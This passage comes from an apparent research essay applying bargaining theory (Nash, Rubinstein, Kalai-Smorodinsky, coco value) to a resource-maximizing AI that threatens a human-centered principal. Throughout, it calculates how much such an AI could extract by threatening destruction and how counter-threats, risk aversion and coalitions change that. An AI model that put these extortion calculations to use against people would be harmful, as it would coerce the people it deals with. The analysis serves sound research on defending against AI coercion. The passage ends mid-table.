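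Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) deals with limits of this kind. A probe leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light-years away. Measured in today's distances, that boundary moves inwards by about one light-year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so a rough calculation is that each year of delay shrinks the reachable volume by about three parts in 16 billion, which means losing about one reachable galaxy in five billion.

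Suppose a paperclip maximizer has no rivals and doubles its capital every year. An attack that destroys 99.9% of its capital sets it back ten years. That delay reduces its final holdings, once it has settled every galaxy it can reach, by about two billionths, so it would concede almost nothing to prevent the attack. It would mind a small risk of permanent exclusion much more. By Bostrom's figures, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is as bad as a delay of more than a thousand years.

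This argument does not apply when a growth maximizer is racing a rival for the same galaxies, because even a short delay can let the rival get there first. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) found that when two groups of the same species race to settle the universe, the one with more resources completely shuts out the other, at least under what he calls conditions of transparency. If two rivals start out equal, losing half its capital would reduce one side's share to a third under steady exponential growth, but could reduce it to zero in such a race. A much smaller loss could also reduce it to zero, unless the rivals had agreed beforehand on how to divide what they reach.

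### Who can afford to keep bargaining?

Delay affects bargaining even if nobody threatens to destroy anything, because the side that minds waiting more settles for less. Ariel Rubinstein worked out how much less in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). In his model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a prize. A party that rejects an offer makes its own after a short delay. Neither gets anything until they agree, and each knows how much the other dislikes waiting.

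Let the prize be 1 and the time between offers be Δ. Party A discounts the future at rate a, so a prize that arrives one round later is worth only δ_A = e^(−aΔ) times as much to it. Party B discounts at rate b, so its factor is δ_B = e^(−bΔ). When A makes an offer, it keeps x for itself and gives B just enough to stop B from waiting a round and making its own offer, in which B would keep y. When B makes an offer, it does the same to A. So

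1 − x = δ_B · y and 1 − y = δ_A · x,

which together give

x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A · δ_B).

As the time between offers gets very short, it no longer matters who goes first, and x approaches b/(a + b), so each side's share is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Equally patient parties split the prize evenly, as in the Nash solution with equal starting positions.

An owner whose capital doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. If it could have invested the prize at that rate, its discount rate is also 0.69. Against a human-centered principal with a discount rate of 0.05, it gets 0.05/(0.05 + 0.69), or about 7% of the prize, so on these figures rapid growth is a serious handicap in bargaining.

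Waiting handicaps the growth maximizer only if it can reinvest the prize at its full growth rate and cares about its wealth at a date before that growth ends. The prize must also not grow in the meantime. If the two sides are arguing over a factory that a neutral manager keeps expanding by 100% a year, the growth maximizer loses nothing by waiting for it.

The growth maximizer must also be short of credit. If it could borrow all it wanted at 5% during the talks, it could invest the loan at once and repay it from the prize, so waiting would cost it only 5% a year. Lenders may refuse, particularly if they doubt it will win anything. And the human-centered principal must be unable or unwilling to invest at the same rate as the growth maximizer. If she copies its investments, as Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests she can, a year's wait costs them both the same, and they split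 the prize evenly.

The 7% figure understates the pressure on a growth maximizer when a dispute also stops its other business. If a court freezes 1,000 units of its capital during a dispute over a prize of 100, the maximizer loses about 13 units of growth each week. After about eight weeks, it would have lost the value of the entire prize.

Yearly doubling can't last long by cosmic standards. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so an owner that started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it every year would use all the Sun's output in about 44 years. It would then have to expand to other stars, and even at the speed of light, the volume it occupied would grow only with the cube of the elapsed time. Its growth rate after t years would be 3/t, or 0.3% a year after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million.

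A fixed ceiling on its holdings can make a growth maximizer patient long before it reaches that ceiling. If it cares only about its final holdings and has no rivals, getting capital this year rather than next just means reaching the ceiling a year earlier. Its discount rate is then the rate at which galaxies become unreachable, about one in five billion per year. If it bargained over how to divide some of those galaxies with someone who discounts at 5% per year, Rubinstein's formula would give it all but about four billionths of them.

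The growth maximizer's opponent in the talks may also be its rival for the galaxies. A dispute that halts both sides' expansion for the same length of time gives neither an advantage, so the growth maximizer still has little to lose by waiting. But if the dispute halts only the growth maximizer, it has to settle quickly or lose galaxies to its rival.

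## Do counter-threats against growth restore equal leverage?

An opponent who can destroy or stall a growth maximizer's capital can respond to a threat with one of their own. In the forest example near the start, only one side had a weapon, so the owner of the forest could only pay. How much better she does with her own weapon depends on how the two threats combine.

Nash dealt with this in 1953 by adding a stage to his earlier theory. Each side first commits to a threat that it must carry out if talks fail. The two threats together fix the disagreement point. The sides then bargain as before, and if they reach a deal, neither carries out its threat. Both can foresee how the bargaining will go, so each chooses its threat for the effect it will have on the deal.

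The result is simplest when utility is transferable, which means that both sides value every unit of some resource equally and can pay each other in it. Suppose the growth maximizer can do h units of harm at an execution cost of c, and the human-centered principal can do k units of harm in return at a cost of e. If talks fail, the maximizer loses c + k and she loses h + e. A deal saves them h + c + k + e in total, and each gets half of that. Compared with a world without threats, the maximizer therefore gains

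−(c + k) + (h + c + k + e)/2 = [(h − c) − (k − e)]/2.

This formula gives the transfer. If the principal cannot retaliate, k and e are zero, and the formula reduces to (h − c)/2, as in the forest example.

Each side wants to make the threat that maximizes the harm to the other side minus the loss to itself, which may not be the most destructive threat. Suppose a maximizer could burn a forest worth 100 to its owner, losing 5 itself, or flood a valley worth 120, losing 40. It would threaten the forest, because the difference is 95 for the forest and only 80 for the valley.

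*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post about solutions of this type, describes each side here as maximizing its own utility minus the other side's. At this stage, it therefore doesn't matter that the growth maximizer is indifferent rather than malicious. Harming its opponent by one more unit improves its deal as much as losing one less unit itself, so it looks for whatever will hurt her most per unit of its own loss.

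### What a counter-threat is worth

Suppose the maximizer and the human-centered principal each own 100 units of capital. The principal also has fragile goods, such as an old forest, that are worth another 100 to her. The maximizer can destroy them at a cost of 5. If she has no counter-threat, she transfers (100 − 5)/2 = 47.5 units to the maximizer, nearly half her capital.

Now suppose she can destroy 60 units of the maximizer's capital at a cost of 10. Her counter-threat is worth 50 after costs, and the transfer falls to (95 − 50)/2 = 22.5. She may not need to destroy any capital to do this much harm, because for a maximizer that doubles its capital every year, a halt in growth of about 16 months is as bad as losing 60% of its capital.

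If she can destroy all 95 units that the maximizer has left after carrying out its own threat, again losing 10 herself, the transfer is (95 − 85)/2 = 5, and the two sides are almost equally strong.

But if the fragile goods are worth 250 to her, even this counter-threat doesn't restore equal leverage. Without it, the formula gives a transfer of 122.5, which is more than the 100 units of capital she owns, so the maximizer takes all of them. With it, the transfer is (245 − 85)/2 = 80, so she still hands over four-fifths of her capital even though she can leave the maximizer with nothing.

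A maximizer cannot lose more than it owns, but she can value a forest at more than everything the maximizer owns. If the maximizer has W units and she can destroy whatever it has left after spending c on an attack, then k = W − c, and the transfer becomes (h + e − W)/2. The maximizer's execution cost drops out because she would otherwise have destroyed the units it spends on the attack.

The transfer is zero only if W, the maximizer's holdings within reach of her weapons, equals h, the value of her goods, plus e, the amount her counter-threat uses up. If her goods are worth 250 and her counter-threat uses up 10, the maximizer would need to have 260 units within reach of her weapons before she could match its threat.

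The effect of a counter-threat depends as much on what she would lose by carrying it out as on what the maximizer would lose. If destroying 60 units of the maximizer's capital meant losing 60 units of her own, the transfer would stay at 47.5. In this model, a blockade that hurts both economies equally gives her no leverage, however much damage it does.

The maximizer would pay her if her fragile goods were worth only 50 and she could destroy all of its remaining capital, since the transfer would then be (45 − 85)/2 = −20. The formula is the same whoever threatened first, so a counter-threat differs from a threat only in name. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes a similar problem in practice, where someone who builds up strong counter-threats may look just like someone preparing to extort others.

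These figures are for a maximizer that can destroy only her fragile goods. It would have more leverage if it could also destroy her ordinary capital.

They also assume that the maximizer has linear utility. An owner that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth minds being nearly wiped out much more than the number of units would suggest. Suppose the fragile goods are again worth 100, and the principal can destroy 90 of the maximizer's remaining 95 units at a cost of 10. A linear maximizer would still collect (95 − 80)/2 = 7.5 units. Utility is no longer transferable if the maximizer is logarithmic, so the formula doesn't apply, but the Nash solution does. If x is the transfer, the product to maximize is

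ln((100 + x)/5) × (110 − x),

which is largest at about x = −40. The logarithmic maximizer pays 40 units to an opponent from whom the linear one would have extracted 7.5. Both face the same weapons, and they differ only in their attitude to risk.

### The same answer by another route

Nash proposed one of several solutions to the problem of bargaining with threats. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, observed that the major ones, including those of Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, all give the same answer when two players have transferable utility and full information. They also found a formula for this answer that doesn't require working through Nash's two stages.

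If an outcome gives one player A and the other B, each payoff can be written as the average of the two plus or minus half the difference:

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2 and B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2.

The averages form a game in which both players want the same thing, and the half-differences form a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Kalai and Kalai solve the games separately and add the results. They call the sum the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive.

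Their example has two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they can sell 100. Vendors who choose the same place split the customers. The weaker vendor makes $1 per hot dog and the stronger makes $2. Together they earn the most, $240 or an average of $120 each, when the stronger vendor takes the beach and the weaker one takes the airport. In the zero-sum game, both go to the beach, where the stronger vendor makes $100 and the weaker one $50, so half the difference is $25. The coco value is therefore $120 minus $25, or $95, for the weaker vendor and $120 plus $25, or $145, for the stronger. They end up with these amounts if the stronger vendor takes the beach and pays the other $55 to stay away.

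The weaker vendor threatens to come to the beach too. This isn't extortion, but the same calculation applies to forests and factories. The table shows the calculation when the fragile goods are worth 100 and the principal can destroy 60 units of the maximizer's capital.

| What happens | Maximizer has | Principal has | Average | Half the difference (maximizer minus principal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
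| Neither attacks | 100 | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Only the maximizer attacks | 95 | 100 | 97.5 | −2.5 |
| Only the principal attacks | 40 | 190 | 115 | −75 |
| Both attack | 35 | 90 | 62.5 | −27.5 |

The best average is 150, when neither attacks. In the zero-sum game, the maximizer wants the last column to be as high as possible and the principal wants it to be as low as possible. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and the result is −27.5. The maximizer's coco value is 150 − 27.5 = 122.5, which is its original 100 plus the transfer of 22.5.

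The table is hardly necessary when each side has only one weapon, but it becomes useful when each side has many options that interact, such as when the principal can spend her resources on either guarding the forest or retaliating. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), a short summary of the theory, notes that a computer can find the value in polynomial time, so the computing time does not grow exponentially with the number of options. AI negotiators could therefore calculate the value for much larger games than this one.

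Kalai and Kalai justify the coco value by proving that it is the only value that meets six conditions. One is that the players together get the largest total payoff available. Another is that a player who gets more than her opponent under every combination of actions never ends up with less than her opponent. A third is that taking an option away from a player never makes her better off. By this third condition, having a counter-threat never makes the human-centered principal worse off, though it may make the other side worse off.

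Kalai and Kalai intended their rule for an arbitrator seeking an efficient and fair outcome, and did not claim to describe how people actually bargain. "Fair" has a narrow sense here, since an arbitrator following the rule would tell the forest's owner to pay 22.5 units to the party threatening to burn it.

### Allies with weapons

A human-centered principal without weapons might hope that someone else will retaliate for her. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) describes how Kohlberg and Neyman extended Nash's solution to any number of players. They consider every division of the players into two camps and define a camp's threat power as its total payoff minus the other camp's when each tries to maximize its own lead. To find a player's value, they average the threat power of the camps that include that player within each camp size, then average the results across sizes.

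Suppose the owner of the forest has 100 units of capital and goods worth another 100 but cannot retaliate. Her neighbor has 100 units and no fragile goods, and can destroy 60 units of the maximizer's capital at a cost of 10. For the maximizer, the calculation runs as follows:

- Alone against the other two, it has a threat power of −155. It starts 200 behind them, its attack on the forest improves the difference by 95, and the neighbor's attack worsens it by 50.
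- With the neighbor against the owner, it has 95. With the owner against the neighbor, it has 150. The average is 122.5.
- All three together have 400, with nobody against them.

The maximizer's value is (−155 + 122.5 + 400)/3 = 122.5, the same as when the owner had the weapon. But the same calculation gives the owner 152.5 and the neighbor 125. The neighbor's weapon reduces what the maximizer keeps and leaves the neighbor 25 units better off, but the owner still loses 47.5 units, as much as if nobody could retaliate.

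This happens because the neighbor is free to side with either the owner or the maximizer, and the maximizer rewards him for not attacking. If the neighbor and the owner first bind themselves to bargain as one party, they lose 22.5 units in total, which they can divide however they agree. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential victims should pledge to support each other against threats. In this example, having a well-armed neighbor is not enough, so the owner would need such a pledge.

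### Why Baumann's ratios give a different impression

Tobias Baumann, who writes about how conflict between agents could cause suffering on a large scale, makes counter-threats look much more powerful. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000. Baumann judges her prospects by three ratios:

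- Alice's gain if Bob pays, divided by her loss if she carries out the threat: 1,000/500 = 2.
- Bob's loss if he pays, divided by the further loss he suffers if he refuses and she presses the button: 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- The threat ratio, which is the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice: 10,000/500 = 20.

His rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if Alice's gain-to-loss ratio is above 1, Bob's ratio is below 1 and the threat ratio is above 1. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, her gain-to-loss ratio would be 0.2, too low for the threat to work well. If she demanded $9,000, Bob's ratio would be 9, and he might as well refuse. If the button also destroyed all of Alice's money, the threat ratio would be 1, and Bob would have little reason to believe her.

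In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob also gets a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, her button effectively costs her $2,500 and him $11,000 (his balance can go below zero). Alice's gain-to-loss ratio falls from 2 to 0.4 and her threat ratio from 20 to 4.4, so her threat no longer works well by the rule of thumb.

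In the Nash model, Bob transfers (10,000 − 500)/2 = $4,750 to Alice without his button and (9,500 − 1,000)/2 = $4,250 with it. His counter-threat therefore saves him only $500, although it seems to defeat Alice's extortion in the other framework.

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the demand. When Baumann gives Bob a button, he leaves Alice's demand at $1,000, a small demand from someone who can ruin him. In Nash's model, the two sides negotiate the amount, and at the sum it predicts, Alice passes all three of Baumann's tests even when Bob can retaliate.

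| | $1,000 demand, no retaliation | $1,000 demand, Bob retaliates | $4,250 demand, Bob retaliates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's gain divided by her loss | 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Bob's loss from paying divided by his further loss from refusing | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Threat ratio | 20 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Baumann left open how a threatener would choose her demand if she could set it freely, though he expected her to face trade-offs. Nash's model is one way to answer that question.

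The other part of the disagreement is about what happens if Bob refuses. In Nash's model, the sides always reach a deal, so the losses Alice risks affect the terms but never occur. Baumann compares what Alice gains if the threat works with what she loses if it fails, which matters only if the threat might fail. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, used a similar setup in which the victim either complies or resists, and the threatener then either accepts this or punishes him.

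If Alice is bound to press the button whenever Bob refuses, her gain-to-loss ratio, r, determines the highest chance of refusal she can accept. If p is the chance that he refuses, she gains on average from making the threat when r(1 − p) is greater than p, so the limit is r/(1 + r). For a demand of $1,000, this is 67% without Bob's button and 29% with it. That difference could well deter a threatener who is unsure whether her victim will pay, even though it would hardly affect the terms if both knew that he would.

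For the growth maximizer, this makes counter-threats look considerably stronger than they do from the transfers alone. The table uses the Nash model's predicted demands.

| Fragile goods are worth | Capital the principal can destroy | Transfer | Maximizer's loss if talks fail | Highest chance of refusal at which the threat pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 47.5 | 5 | 90% |
| 100 | 60 | 22.5 | 65 | 26% |
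| 100 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 250 | 95 | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Without a counter-threat, the maximizer can threaten almost anybody, since it risks 5 units to gain 47.5. Once the principal can destroy 60 units, the maximizer should threaten her only if it is fairly confident that she will pay. A maximizer that risks all its capital cannot gain more than its opponent has, so its gain-to-loss ratio against an opponent with equal capital cannot exceed 1, however much she loves her forest. She may lose more than the maximizer if talks fail, but the maximizer would still lose everything it has.

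Which approach is more realistic depends on how well the sides can predict each other. Two AIs that can verify each other's commitments and know each other's values are closer to Nash's bargainers, so a counter-threat would mainly affect how much one side concedes. If the maximizer has to guess whether its opponent will give in, the counter-threat may deter it from making a threat at all. That would help the opponent most if she is known to be stubborn, though the maximizer might still guess wrong and attack.

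### Commitment, values and units

Nash's formula gives a counter-threat its full weight only if the maximizer is certain that the principal will carry it out. If the maximizer thinks she would retaliate only half the time, a counter-threat worth 50 after costs counts as 25, and the transfer rises from 22.5 to 35. If it thinks she would never retaliate, the transfer returns to 47.5. The maximizer's own threat also counts for less if the principal doubts that it will be carried out.

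Nash assumed that both sides can bind themselves to their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extended his reasoning to two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and argued that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in a single encounter. If so, counter-threats would work better between firms or states that expect to keep dealing with each other than for someone who faces a maximizer once.

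Both sides must also know what the other stands to lose. It is fairly easy to estimate how much a data center adds to a growth maximizer's capital, but much harder to tell whether a forest is worth 40 or 250 to the woman who owns it, and she has a reason to understate its value. Baumann lists hiding or misrepresenting one's values as a defense against extortion, because a threatener then can't find the most effective threat. If the maximizer believed the forest was worth only 40 to her, the counter-threat worth 50 would more than match its threat, and by the formula it should pay her 7.5 units. But a maximizer that underestimates her attachment may burn the forest in a dispute that she would have paid a lot to settle.

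Kalai and Kalai allow private information only about things that both players can check afterwards. In a variant of their hot-dog example, the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy ones, and both kinds of day are equally likely. If only the weaker vendor knows the weather in advance, her value rises from $95 to $115. They exclude the satisfaction a person gets from owning a work of art, because nobody else can ever observe it. Others can't observe a fragile good's value to its owner either.

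The formula also subtracts one side's losses from the other's, so it needs a common unit. Here the unit is the capital she would give up to save the forest. She values the forest at 250 units, which is more than she owns, so the figure has to describe what she would give if she were richer or what risks she would take to protect the forest. Some people would refuse to put any price on a child or a sacred place. If no amount of capital would compensate them for the loss, no counter-threat against capital can match the threat.

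Even when all this holds, people may respond less to threats than the theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had subjects divide a sum of money with a series of opponents. Both sides knew what each would get if they failed to agree, and these amounts were random and usually unequal. When either side's fallback payment changed, the outcome moved only about half as much as predicted. This was true both when the two sides made simultaneous demands and when they bargained freely, and it persisted in later rounds.

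If the same were true of threats, the transfer without a counter-threat would be about 24 units instead of 47.5, and a counter-threat worth 50 would reduce it by about 12 instead of 25. But Anbarci and Feltovich did not let their subjects threaten each other. They also showed that risk aversion cannot account for the weak response, while a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can, and they favor that explanation. A growth maximizer doesn't care about its opponent's payoff, so it has no such reason to demand less from her.

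## Would equal leverage leave each side with what it had?

In most of the examples so far, both sides started with 100 units of capital, so a transfer of zero left them with equal capital. Equal leverage has very different results when one side is much richer. In Christiano's example of value-sensitive bargaining, agents who hold 1% of the world threaten to destroy it unless everyone else agrees to an even split.

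Let the whole world be worth 1, and suppose that both sides value resources linearly. If talks fail, both have nothing. If x is the minority's share, the Nash solution maximizes

x(1 − x),

which is largest at x = 1/2. The minority has therefore asked for exactly what the theory predicts. Neither the 1% nor the 99% appears in the product, because after the end of the world nobody owns anything.

The transfer formula from the previous section gives the same answer. With 100 units in the world, the majority would lose 99 and the minority would lose 1, so the minority gains (99 − 1)/2 = 49 units.

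Milder destruction also favors the poorer side. Suppose a growth maximizer owns 10 units, its opponent owns 90, and a war would destroy half of each side's holdings. The opponent would lose 45 units and the maximizer 5, so the opponent transfers 20 units, which triples the maximizer's capital. The poorer side gains whenever both stand to lose the same fraction, because both keep what they had only if they stand to lose the same number of units.

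So a growth maximizer can profit from a threat of mutual destruction even though it would lose everything too. It profits because it owns little, not because it is indifferent. A forest lover who owned 1% of the world would gain just as much from the same threat, and a maximizer that owned 99% would have to hand over 49 units.

A maximizer gradually loses this advantage as its share of the world's capital grows. If it starts with 1% and doubles its capital every year while everyone else doubles theirs every two years, it will own half of all capital after about 13 years. From then on, a weapon that could destroy everything would favor its opponents.

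### Outcomes worse than nothing

Indifference does matter if the human-centered principal can end up worse off than with nothing. Suppose the worst thing the maximizer can do to her is worth −m, on a scale where owning the whole world is worth 1 and owning nothing is worth 0. The maximizer still has nothing if talks fail. The product to maximize is now

x(1 − x + m),

which is largest at x = (1 + m)/2. If m is 0.5, the maximizer gets 75% of the world. If m is 1 or more, it gets everything.

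These figures depend on Nash's theory, which is one of several. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, dropped Nash's condition that removing deals the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. They replaced it with a monotonicity condition, which roughly requires that a side not end up worse off when new deals let it get more whatever the other side gets. In the deal that meets their conditions, each side gains the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

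With m at 0.5, the most that the maximizer can gain is the whole world, or 1. The most that the principal can gain is 1.5, because she would go from −0.5 to 1. The deal must therefore satisfy

x/1 = (1.5 − x)/1.5,

so x = 0.6. The maximizer gets 60% of the world instead of 75%. A worse threat makes the principal more eager for a deal, but it also increases the most that she could gain, which counts in her favor under this rule.

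Under another rule, equal sacrifice, each side gives up the same amount compared with the best deal it could hope for. Here, the best deal for each side is the whole world, however bad the threat is, so they split the world evenly. The table shows the maximizer's share under each rule.

| Principal's worst outcome | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal sacrifice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
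| −0.5 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| −1 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| −4 | 100% | 83% | 50% |

The rules give the same result when both sides would end up with nothing, so the minority's gain in Christiano's example is the same whichever rule is right. But the further gain from threatening something worse than nothing depends almost entirely on the choice of rule.

A rule that gives little weight to threats discourages people from preparing them, which is one reason to prefer it. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, modelled two sides who first spend resources on "guns" and then divide disputed land by a rule they both expect to follow. If the sides are alike, both do better under equal sacrifice than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because they waste less on guns. Both do worst under a rule that splits the gains over the disagreement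 point equally, which would give the same shares as Nash's in the table above. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can do real good even where everybody arms, but they find no rule that is best for both sides when the two are very different.

Gains from trade may make such a norm easier to sustain. According to *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, which extends this model, Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, but at least one of the other rules can support peace without arms if the gains from trade are large. A growth maximizer and a human-centered principal may have a lot to gain from trade, since they want different things from the same galaxies.

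The maximizer would still need a reason to accept the norm. With m at 0.5, it gets 75% of the world under Nash's rule and 50% under equal sacrifice. If arming shrinks the world to W, the maximizer gets (W + 0.5)/2 under Nash's rule, which is less than 0.5 only if W is less than 0.5. It would therefore prefer equal sacrifice only if the norm prevented an arms race that would use up more than half the world.

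### A maximizer that fears ruin

All these maximizers have linear utility. One with logarithmic utility is a much weaker bargainer, because it minds ruin so much more. Suppose it would keep 1% of the world after a fight, while its opponent has linear utility and would be left with nothing. The product to maximize is

ln(x/0.01) × (1 − x),

which is largest at x = 0.24. The logarithmic maximizer gets about 24% of the world, where a linear one would get 50.5%. The choice of theory matters less here, since the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give it about 28%.

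The logarithmic maximizer does so badly because extra resources increase its gain proportionally less than they increase its opponent's. At an even split, it has already gained ln 50, or about 3.9, compared with a fight. Another 1% of the world would add only 0.02, increasing its gain by 0.5%, while giving the same 1% to its opponent would increase the opponent's gain by 2%. Moving resources from the maximizer to its opponent therefore increases the product of the two gains until the maximizer is down to 24%.

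The next table combines this weakness with the principal's fear of outcomes worse than nothing. It shows the maximizer's share under Nash's rule.

| Maximizer keeps after a fight | Linear, principal's worst is 0 | Logarithmic, principal's worst is 0 | Linear, principal's worst is −0.5 | Logarithmic, principal's worst is −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 55% | 41% | 80% | 55% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 24% | 75.5% | 33% |
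| 0.1% | 50% | 16% | 75% | 23% |

A logarithmic maximizer that would keep 1% gets only a third of the world even if it can threaten the principal with an outcome worth −0.5 to her. To get half, it would need to threaten her with an outcome worth about −1.5, and a linear maximizer with that threat would already take everything.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general result of this kind in 1981. As Rausser and Simon restate it in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016), any opponent does better against a bargainer who is more averse to every risk than against one who is less averse. This holds for both Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

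The result can also work against the human-centered principal. Her utility is linear in these examples, but people are usually averse to losing the wealth that pays for what they care about. If she also has logarithmic utility and would also keep 1% after a fight, the split is even again. If she is logarithmic and the maximizer is linear, and a fight would leave her with 1% and the maximizer with nothing, then she, not the maximizer, gets 24%.

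Rausser and Simon show that the result is fragile because it requires the weaker bargainer to be more averse to all risks, including the risk that talks break down. Someone can be more cautious about every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. An AI that invests its principal's money conservatively therefore won't necessarily make concessions under threat, because that depends on how it compares a poor deal with no deal.

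Fear of ruin can even help a party if the deal is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a party worse off than having no agreement. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such a risk. If a deal required the maximizer to disarm, for example, its opponent might later seize all its capital. A logarithmic maximizer would demand far more than a linear one to take that chance, and might refuse any terms.

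Experiments with people offer some support for these predictions. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) found in three experiments that risk aversion was a disadvantage except when a deal could turn out worse than disagreement. But they noted that, for the sums at stake, this effect might be smaller than some that earlier experiments had found for focal points, which are obvious solutions to agree on.

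### Can the majority refuse?

Few people would expect the owners of 99% of the world to hand over half of it. Christiano responded to his own example by arguing that a majority can often stop a minority from acting. In the model, this changes the disagreement point. Suppose the majority has a 90% chance of preventing the destruction and would take everything if it succeeded. Without a deal, the minority gets nothing either way, while the majority gets an expected 90% of the world. The two sides bargain only over the remaining 10%, and the minority gets half of that, or 5% of the world.

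This is a tenth of what the minority could demand from a defenseless majority, but five times what it owned. The majority would need a 98% chance of success to hold the minority to its original 1%. If failure were worth −0.5 to the majority instead of 0, it would need almost 99%. Christiano's reply is therefore good if the majority can act before the minority has a weapon, but weaker if the majority has to disarm a minority ready to use one.

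How well the minority does also depends on whether the majority bargains as one party. Suppose the majority splits into 99 equal groups, as in Taylor's symmetry argument, and all 100 parties get nothing unless they all agree. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 1%, so the party that made the threat gains nothing from it.

That calculation leaves out deals between smaller groups. Kohlberg and Neyman's method, which includes them, gives the threatener 25.5% if it alone has the weapon, much more than 1% but only about half of what it could get from a united majority. Unarmed owners who unite against a party that can destroy everything therefore make its threat more profitable, unlike the forest's owner in the previous section, who gained by binding herself to an armed neighbor.

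Existing ownership might also protect the majority by serving as a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling recognized that precedents can be focal points. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* gives the example of entitlements from earlier agreements, and notes that once people settle on an outcome, it can have lasting effects on how they bargain. If everybody expects owners to keep what they have, a minority that demands half the world can expect a refusal and may not think the demand is worth the risk.

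But an even split is a focal point too, and in Christiano's example it favors the minority. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn the amounts they would receive if talks failed. About a quarter of the time, one person had earned more than half of the money being divided and so would have lost by agreeing to an equal split. Subjects still made less use of a strong bargaining position than the theory predicts, even though they had earned it. This doesn't suggest that past ownership would be a very strong anchor.

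In Anbarci and Feltovich's earlier experiment, deals moved only half as far as predicted when fallback payments changed, which gives a rough idea of how much an anchor might matter. If the same were true of a threat to destroy the world, the minority would go from 1% to about 25% instead of 50%, which is still 25 times what it owned before. A growth maximizer, which doesn't care about the other side's payoff, would respect existing ownership only if it believed its opponents would refuse to give up more.

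A focal point based on ownership may also stop working after the first concession. Once the majority has handed over a quarter of the world, the new holdings are the precedent for the next dispute.

### What a few executed threats could cost

If the two sides misjudge each other, one may carry out its threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill think much of the future's value could be lost this way, even if it happens rarely. They ask what would happen if executed threats took up "a small but meaningful fraction" of all the resources anyone ever uses.

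Suppose that fraction is 1%, and people use the other 99% well. If a unit of resources does as much harm when used to carry out a threat as it does good elsewhere, the total value is 99 − 1 = 98, so the loss is trivial. If it does 50 times as much harm, the total is 49, and about half the value is gone. At 100 times, the total is −1, which is worse than an empty universe. A threatener looks for the harm its opponent minds most per unit of resources, so the ratio could be high.

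The loss also depends on how goods and bads add up. On some moral views, there is a limit to how good the future can be, and beyond some point more happy lives add almost nothing. Someone who holds such a view might subtract all the bads from all the goods before applying the limit. In a very large future, a small fraction of bads would then hardly matter, because enough good would remain to reach the limit. Forethought considers a mostly great future likely on this view, as long as bads don't weigh much more than goods.

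Someone else might apply separate limits to the value of goods and bads, say +1 and −1. A future with trillions of happy lives and millions of atrocities could reach both limits and be worth nothing overall. If goods have a limit but bads do not, the same future would probably be worse than nothing. On such views, having more resources to spend on good things does not make up for the threats that are carried out.

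If there is no limit to how good the future can be and bad things don't count especially heavily, Forethought is unsure whether the future will be mostly great. The main obstacle is then that people with different values want the same resources, and threats matter less. On most of the other views it considers, executed threats could make the future much worse, so Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice.

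The argument shows how much could be at stake, but not that the loss is likely, because it includes no estimate of how often anyone would carry out a threat. It applies most directly when the principal's worst outcome is below zero. The possibility of such an outcome lets a maximizer demand 75% of the world instead of half, and it also makes a failed negotiation so bad for everyone who shares the principal's values.

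A legal ban on threats would let each side keep what it had, if someone could enforce it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all sides would accept such a system or that it would be stable. In Christiano's example, a ban would leave the minority with 1% of the world instead of 50%, so the minority would have no reason to agree unless the majority could force it to.

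## What does carrying out a threat cost each side?

In the examples above, the growth maximizer loses 5 units by burning the forest, plus whatever its opponent destroys in return. Anyone who carries out a threat also can no longer use it in later talks, and may lose trade, damage their reputation or fall behind a rival. A human-centered principal faces the same kinds of loss from retaliating, and also has a moral reason not to do it.

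| Cost | For the growth maximizer | For the human-centered principal |
| --- | --- | --- |
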